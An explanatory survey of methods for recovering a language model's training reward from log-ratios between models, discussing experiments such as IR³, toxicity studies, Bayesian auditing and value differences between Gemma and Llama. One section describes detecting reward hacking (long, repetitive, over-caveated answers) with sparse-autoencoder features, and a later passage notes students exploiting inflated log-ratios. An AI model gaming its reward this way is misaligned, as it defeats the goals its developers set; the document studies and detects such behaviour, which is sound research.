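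The Spearman correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 examples to 0.89 with 50,000, but using 100,000 examples or doubling the size of the network gave no further improvement. Raising K from 4 to 16 added 0.01 and took almost four times as long. If sampling error were the main problem, the correlation should have kept rising. The remaining gap may come from unfinished training, which makes the log-ratio itself differ from the reward, or from the prompt constants. Unlike the researchers, an outside observer would have to choose settings without seeing how they affect agreement with the true reward.

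### Retraining on the recovered reward

The researchers also trained the original generator again, this time on the recovered reward, to see whether it would end up like the first trained model (the target). They compared this with two simpler ways of copying the target. One was to fine-tune the generator on the target's outputs, and the other was DPO, with the target's outputs as the chosen responses and the generator's as the rejected ones.

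| Model | KL divergence from the target | Average true reward | Win rate against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, before retraining | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the target's outputs | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Trained with DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Target | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

*IR³* describes the recovered reward as functionally equivalent to the true one, which is nearly right in terms of quality. The retrained model achieved 94% of the target's gain in true reward, and GPT-4, as the judge, only slightly preferred the target. But retraining removed only about half of the divergence between the two models, reducing it from 0.0458 to 0.024, so their outputs still differ even though their average quality is similar.

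Some of the remaining divergence may come from randomness in training. A second run on the true reward would have shown how much, but the paper doesn't include one. The units are also uncertain, though the figures are probably averages per token. If 0.0458 nats were the divergence for whole responses, Pinsker's inequality would limit the total variation distance to 0.15, and the generator would win at least 35% of comparisons instead of 18%. Some divergences are also ten times larger in the paper's text than in its tables, so only the ratios between them seem safe to use.

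Tilting p by the log-ratio gives back q whatever the true reward was, so even a perfect retraining result would not have shown that the log-ratio matches the true reward. Retraining tests how well the network estimated the log-ratio and how well the second training run worked. Only the direct comparison with the true reward tests whether the log-ratio and the reward agree. DPO's better result makes sense for the same reason. With β = 1 and unlimited pairs of this kind, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained model equals the target, so DPO can copy the target without a separate reward.

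An explicit reward is still useful because researchers can break it into parts. *IR³* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward is a linear function of this representation, so it splits into a sum of contributions from the features. The researchers then looked for features that contributed an unusually large amount to the reward of known examples of reward hacking. For a reward model biased towards long answers, they found 22 such features, in groups such as repetition and unnecessary caveats.

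The total contribution of the flagged features distinguished hacked from normal responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original reward model's reward scored 0.68 to 0.72. This suggests that the log-ratio captures both a selector's intended goals and its mistakes. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 hacked examples, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like.

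### Earlier experiments on toxicity

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues had already tried to recover a known reward, using much smaller models. They trained Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a linear reward to the model's internal representation of each text.

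The experimenters used a max-margin loss instead of contrastive estimation. This loss falls as the learned reward scores the trained model's output further above the original's, and it penalises gaps in the wrong direction twice as heavily. Minimising it does not make the learned reward converge to the log-ratio. The experimenters also paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the original, which an observer could do only if they already suspected that the reward concerned toxicity.

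The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with a reported accuracy of 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. The breakdown for the 500 held-out sentences implies lower figures, 74.6% and 84.6%. For the larger model, the recovered reward agreed with the true reward model on only 72.0% of these sentences. On another 14.6%, it matched the human label when the true reward model did not. These matches help make it a decent toxicity detector, but they are errors in the reconstruction, because the larger model was trained on the true reward model's outputs, including the incorrect ones.

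Joselowitz and colleagues also tried to recover the reward from models whose training had gone badly and barely reduced their toxicity. The reward recovered from the smaller model classified every sentence as non-toxic. This is expected, because if training hardly changes the model, the log-ratio is close to zero everywhere and contains almost no information about the reward.

Joselowitz and colleagues found that the recovered reward was not unique. Over 60 rounds of fitting, they obtained eight versions for the smaller model that classified about equally well but assigned different values. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others gave harmless sentences large rewards. They see this as an advantage because developers can choose the version that suits their needs. It is a problem for an observer who wants to know the actual reward, but it comes partly from the method. The exact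 log-ratio would determine the reward gaps between responses up to scale, whereas good classification requires only that most sentences fall on the right side of a threshold.

When they retrained the smaller model on a recovered reward, 6.2% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 6.7% after training on the true reward and 12.4% before either kind of training. For the larger model, training on the true reward lowered toxicity only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so the 22.3% toxicity after training on a recovered reward is weak evidence of success.

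### Reporting a range of rewards

Several rewards may fit the same model's behaviour. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends describing the whole set instead of giving a single estimate, so that developers can bound the probability of harmful actions in new situations.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian statistics to infer a probability distribution over rewards. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features from a language model, R(y) = θ·φ(y), and begin with a bell-curve prior centred on zero for each weight in θ. They update this prior with pairs of outputs, one from the trained model and one from the original. The likelihood has the same form as in contrastive estimation with K = 1.

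This model assumes that the reward depends on the response but not on the prompt. A single constant then replaces the separate one for each prompt, so the observer can compare responses to different prompts. The assumption is reasonable for toxicity but less so for helpfulness, since a reply that helps with one question may be useless for another.

When the true reward was a toxicity classifier, the average recovered reward picked out the trained model's output in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. With a helpfulness reward, the figure was about 73% for both models. The accuracies in *IR³* measure agreement with the true reward, so they aren't comparable with these. In the four-answer example, even someone who knew the reward exactly would pick out the tilted system's response only 77% of the time, because the generator's response sometimes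 has the higher reward. We don't know the corresponding limit for the Llama models, so we can't tell whether 75% is good.

Bou and colleagues also report that the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, but their figures conflict. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and the squared difference for a wrong pick is at least 0.25. Their method is wrong in 25% of pairs, so its Brier score must be at least 0.062, but they report 0.053. They rescaled the probabilities before scoring them, which may explain the discrepancy.

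They processed the data in five rounds, using the distribution from each round as the prior for the next. The distribution narrowed, which they describe as a reduction in non-identifiability. But more data from the same two models reduces only sampling uncertainty, which is not quite the same as non-identifiability. The distribution may also be too narrow, because they approximate it by treating the weights as independent. Narrowing did not improve the picks either, since accuracy was 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five.

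When Bou and colleagues retrained the original model on the recovered rewards, they found a difference that accuracy had not shown. The model trained on the first-round reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. The pairs came from two models that both write coherent text, so they contained little evidence about how to score incoherent text. A reward may therefore predict the system's choices well among ordinary responses and still fail when another model is trained on it.

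A wide range of rewards can be a sign of this, because the range is wide for texts unlike those in the data. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the reward identified the affected outputs with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, while the average reward reached at most 0.71. They also stress that the variance has a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data, but a high correlation is unsurprising because in a linear model the variance is itself a kind of squared distance.

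### Accurate picks and accurate rewards

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by giving extra weight to "failures", pairs in which the recovered reward ranks the two outputs wrongly or scores them almost equally. They prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, but the smaller set may not contain the true reward. In the four-answer example, the generator's response has the higher true reward in 13% of pairs. Forcing the system's response to score higher in these pairs pushes the recovered reward away from the true one.

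Their results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model are consistent with this. They measured the distance between the recovered and true rewards after removing differences in level and scale, so that zero means a perfect match. AUC measures how well the recovered reward works as a classifier:

| Method | AUC | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Logistic loss (contrastive, K = 1) | 0.885 | 0.709 |
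| Logistic loss, failures found from the recovered reward | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Logistic loss, failures found from true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The version that classified best was further from the true reward than the ordinary logistic method. *Learning from Failures* states in its text that this version had the smallest distance, but its table contradicts this. Only the versions that used toxicity labels came closer to the true reward than the standard methods, and an outside observer would not have those labels for an unknown reward.

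If both rewards followed bell curves, a distance of 0.709 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.75, and 0.822 to about 0.66. This conversion is rough because toxicity scores often cluster at two extremes, but both correlations are lower than those in *IR³*. A reward can evidently be useful for training even if its values are wrong. In a separate retraining test with a different small model, 6% of outputs were toxic with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9% with a standard recovered reward and 4% with the true one.

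### Known generators and trained selectors

In all four projects, the researchers had the exact model from which training started. An outsider may have to substitute a similar model with distribution p′. Contrastive estimation then converges to log(q/p′), which is the correct log-ratio plus log(p/p′). The estimated reward would include any difference between the two generators, and more samples would not remove this error.

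The selector also acted only through training, so none of the experiments tried to recover a reward from a best-of-n system. Contrastive estimation would work there too. With unlimited data, it would rank the responses to each prompt correctly but usually get the gaps between their rewards wrong. This error would be easy to miss because, for long texts, if the rewards of the generator's drafts follow a bell curve, the Pearson correlation between the reward and the log-ratio is 0.90 for every n above 1, about the same as the correlations in *IR³*.

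## Observation: log-ratios between released models

Many language models have publicly released weights, so anyone can calculate the log-ratio between two of them. In the controlled experiments, the researchers had trained one model from the other, but two released models may have no such connection. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats the log-ratio between Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 models as an implicit reward, in order to investigate where explicit reward models get their values.

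### One-word answers

They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and examined the first token of the reply. A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it writes one, so a single pass through each model gives the exact probability of every possible one-token answer without sampling.

The comparison covers only tokens in both models' vocabularies. Gemma and Llama divide text into tokens differently and have 85,517 tokens in common, about two thirds of Llama's 128,256. Any other token has a probability under only one model, so it has no log-ratio.

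Log-ratios can be misleading even for tokens that both models share. Suppose one model writes "Liberty" as a single token and the other writes "Lib" followed by "erty". The second model will give "Lib" a much higher probability, even if both answer "Liberty" equally often. This may explain why "Lib", "Wis" and "Har" are among the 15 highest-scoring tokens on Llama's side. Formatting causes a similar problem. In the comparison between Llama 3.2 3B and the smallest Gemma model, the lowest-scoring token is a pair of asterisks, which marks the start of bold text. When Gemma puts its answer in bold, the asterisks come first, so the comparison misses the word.

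### Tokens that neither model would write

The plain log-ratio has a more serious problem with rare tokens. In this invented example, p is the first model and q the second:

| Token | p | q | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −0.52 |
| Stray symbol | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 13.8 | 0.000000007 |
| Fragment of code | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹³ | −11.5 | −0.00000006 |

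The stray symbol has by far the largest log-ratio, although the second model would write it only once in a billion answers and the first even less often. The fragment of code has the lowest. Nearly all of the 85,517 tokens in the vocabulary are absurd answers to the question, so such tokens can fill both ends of the ranking.

Training does little to correct errors in such tiny probabilities, so most of the variation among them is probably noise. If q were exactly p tilted by a reward, the log-ratios would be correct, and the selector would give the stray symbol a very high reward.

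Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½·(p + q)·(log q − log p)

In the last column of the table, "Freedom" and "Love" are now at opposite ends of the ranking, and the other two tokens score almost zero. Swapping the models reverses the sign of every score, which only reverses the order of the ranking.

To check the score, they fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer with one of ten words associated with authority, such as "obedience", "duty" and "tradition". On nine new versions of the question, the fine-tuned model always gave one of these words. They compared it with the original model using eight candidate scores, including the plain log-ratio and versions that replace very low probabilities with a fixed minimum. All ten words ranked in the top ten by the weighted score.

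Christian and colleagues describe the weighted score in the main text as better than all the others, but they report in the appendix that weighting by the fine-tuned model's probability alone worked equally well. They chose the average because of its symmetry. The test was fairly easy, since the fine-tuning turned ten rare answers into the only common ones. The result shows that the score detects large changes in a model's outputs. A selector that raised a word's probability from one in a billion to one in ten thousand would produce a log-ratio of 11.5 but a weighted score of only 0.0006.

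### The weighted score is not the reward

In the tilting formula the reward is β times the plain log-ratio, plus a constant. Multiplying by a different weight for each answer breaks this relationship, and the weighted score may even rank answers in the wrong order. This happens on the four-answer prompt where the generator already writes D 80% of the time. With β = 1, the results are:

| Answer | Reward | Generator | System | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
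|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.003 | −2.83 | −0.075 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.008 | −1.83 | −0.053 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.043 | −0.83 | −0.060 |
| D | 3 | 0.8 | 0.946 | 0.17 | 0.146 |

The log-ratios are spaced exactly 1 apart, like the rewards. The weighted score puts B above C because C is more common, so its smaller log-ratio gets a larger weight. The score measures how much an answer contributes to the visible difference between two models, which is reasonable to measure but unsuitable for recovering the selector's reward.

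(Christian and colleagues also define β inconsistently. They tilt by exp(βr) but then write the reward as β times the log-ratio, when it should be the log-ratio divided by β. Since the scale is arbitrary here, this doesn't affect their results.)

### "Freedom" and "Love"

For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scores highest in the direction from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.50. "Love" scores −0.39, lower than every token except the asterisks. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pairing of three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) with seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens.

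These 21 results come from only ten models and two developers, and models in one family usually share much of their training. The results are strong evidence that the two families differ on this question, but they are not 21 independent confirmations.

A word can score low even if Llama gives it often, as long as Gemma gives it more often. Against the largest Gemma model, "Love" scores −0.64 and hardly any other token has a noticeably negative score, which suggests that this Gemma model answers "Love" almost every time. If so, the formula implies that Llama 3.2 3B gives "Love" a probability of about 0.40, so "Love" may be one of Llama's most common answers.

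The gap between the two words widens with model size for Gemma and, with one exception, for Llama. Christian and colleagues conclude that the effect increases with size. But the weighted score also rises when a model concentrates its probability on fewer answers, as the largest Gemma model seems to do, so the trend may reflect more predictable answers as well as a stronger preference.

### Where the difference comes from

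Neither model came from the other through selection. Any pair of distributions yields a reward, so the fact that tilting Gemma by this log-ratio would produce Llama's answers is uninformative. The ratio describes a difference between the two models and does not show that any selector prefers freedom to love.

Each chat model does have its own starting point, a pre-trained model that has only learned to predict text. This allows us to split the log-ratio into three parts:

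log(Llama/Gemma) = log(Llama/pre-trained Llama) − log(Gemma/pre-trained Gemma) + log(pre-trained Llama/pre-trained Gemma)

Only the first two parts can reflect what the developers rewarded after pre-training. The third compares two generators.

Christian and colleagues found evidence that the third part matters. They took 82 nouns from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of values: agency, or individual goals (such as "success"), and communion, or relationships (such as "friendship"). On 27 versions of the question, Llama 3.2 3B ranked the agency words higher than Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma ranked the communion words higher. On 27 versions that asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The pre-trained models showed the same split, so at least some of the difference existed before either developer applied a selector.

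Explicit reward models show it too. Among ten leading open reward models, the six built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than the four built on Gemma did. The difference was medium-sized. The Llama-based models had an average of 2.3 agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, while the Gemma-based models had none, but even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten.

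The developers of these reward models used different data and methods, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own, using identical data and settings for both families. With about 77,000 human comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Largely closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset. A reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both others after that much training.

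A selector may share its generator's preferences if developers built both from the same language model. The log-ratio to the right generator still measures only what selection added, but some of the selector's reward may come from the reward model's pre-training rather than from anything the developers or their human raters intended.

### Using the ratio to label preferences

Christian and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had systematically analysed the implicit reward between two existing language models. However, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already used such rewards in *Dr. SoW* to decide which of two responses is better. They calculated log-ratios between a model people would prefer and one they would like less. If this works, developers can label training data without paying people to compare responses.

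They tested 221 pairs, 100 from ten Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 121 from eleven Mistral models with 7 billion. They used ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, to measure how well each model matches human preferences, and called the difference between two models' scores the alignment gap. They then measured how often the log-ratio picked the better response in RewardBench, a set of human-verified comparisons. Accuracy was about 50% when the gap was near zero and rose as the gap widened.

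Some of this pattern follows from the design. The pair counts, 100 and 121, are the squares of 10 and 11, so the pairs apparently include every combination of models in both orders, as well as each model with itself. Reversing a pair changes the sign of the log-ratio, so an accuracy of 70% becomes 30%, and a model paired with itself has a log-ratio of zero everywhere. The data therefore contain about 100 distinct comparisons, and accuracy must centre on 50% at zero gap. The design does not guarantee that the better-aligned model belongs in the numerator, or that a wider gap gives higher accuracy.

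*CDR* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the same paper, explains that most of the preference-trained models did not learn through DPO. Five of the training methods used no reference model, so the DPO derivation cannot explain why those models' log-ratios predict human choices. A simpler explanation is that whatever makes people prefer one model to another also appears in the responses the preferred model has become more likely to write. The observer needs outside evidence, here the ArenaHard scores, to know which model is better.

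Xu and colleagues recommend using a weak model for the denominator, preferably one without any preference training, and choosing both models from the same family. They started from an experiment with models trained in several rounds of DPO, each round beginning with the previous round's model. The theory suggests comparing each model with its immediate predecessor, but comparing it with the original pre-trained model was more accurate.

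This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. The log-ratio over several rounds is the sum of each round's log-ratio. If every round rewards similar things, the reward gaps add up while the errors partly cancel, so a longer comparison can give a clearer signal.

A weaker denominator was not always better. These are results for Mistral models, with two trained reward models for comparison:

| Method | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall accuracy |
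|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned over pre-trained | 65.6% | 52.8% | 70.0% | 67.0% |
| DPO over pre-trained | 65.6% | 62.8% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| DPO over fine-tuned | 60.5% | 82.4% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| DPO over fine-tuned, with instructions | 56.8% | 91.0% | 88.0% | 82.6% |
| Best trained reward model based on Mistral 7B | 60.5% | 87.0% | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ArmoRM, based on Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 90.5% | 97.3% | 90.4% |

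The overall figures also include a category of easier chat. Comparing the DPO model with the pre-trained model instead of the fine-tuned one lowered the DPO model's accuracy on safety by almost 20 points. The comparison with the pre-trained model also includes the changes in style and format that ordinary fine-tuning makes.

In the row with instructions, Xu and colleagues added guidelines and examples for each type of question to the prompt before calculating both probabilities. When they gave the DPO model the same instructions and asked it directly which response was better, its accuracy was 50.0%, no better than guessing. The model's probabilities therefore contained information about preferences that was missing from its direct answers.

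They also trained Llama 3 8B on preferences labelled by these ratios. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 39.9% when the labels came from the ratio of the DPO model to the fine-tuned one, and to 55.2% when they came from ArmoRM. The ratio of the fine-tuned model to the pre-trained one raised it only to 23.3%, so a ratio that picks the better response 67% of the time may still be almost useless for training.

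### Reusing the effect of training

Developers can also use the log-ratio between two models directly as a reward for training another. Researchers were already doing this in 2024, and several papers from 2026 develop the idea further. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. They show that this is the same as maximising the log-ratio of the teacher to any reference model, with a KL penalty of strength 1 for moving away from that reference. Multiplying the reward by λ gives, up to a constant for each prompt,

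log(student) = log(teacher) + (λ − 1)·log(teacher/reference)

With λ above 1, the student moves further than the teacher did in the direction of the teacher's training. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the improved model to teach a copy of the original. The teacher solved 46.0% of test problems, while the student solved 46.5% with ordinary distillation and 48.0% with λ = 1.25. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the student learning to exploit tokens with excessively large log-ratios. *REOPD* (2026) identifies the same weakness and adjusts the scaling according to how reliable the signal seems.

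Another of their experiments is directly relevant to comparing unrelated models. When the teacher was larger than the student, they could use either the student's starting model or the teacher's as the reference. The teacher's consistently gave better results. Using the student's starting model adds the difference between two generators to the reward, and the third part of the Llama–Gemma ratio is a similar difference.

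Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, trained stronger models using the log-ratio between versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. The small model solved 51.3% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 56.7% fell to about 50% when it learned to imitate the small model, but rose to 63.1% when it learned from the log-ratio. A selector did produce the difference between the two versions of the small model, and the gain suggests that their log-ratio kept some information about the selector's reward that also applied to other models. Feng and colleagues did not test how accurately the log-ratio matched that reward.

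They also encountered two limits familiar from the theory. The pair of models does not reveal the reward's scale, so no fixed penalty suited every student, and they adjusted the penalty during training. The log-ratio also became unreliable where both small models gave the text a low probability. Accuracy was 45.6% when training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens, compared with 48.8% for 2,000 tokens, possibly because the later parts of long responses were unlike anything the small models would write. *D^2-OPD* (2026) addresses the scale problem by using the log-ratio only for the direction of improvement and choosing the size of the student's step separately.
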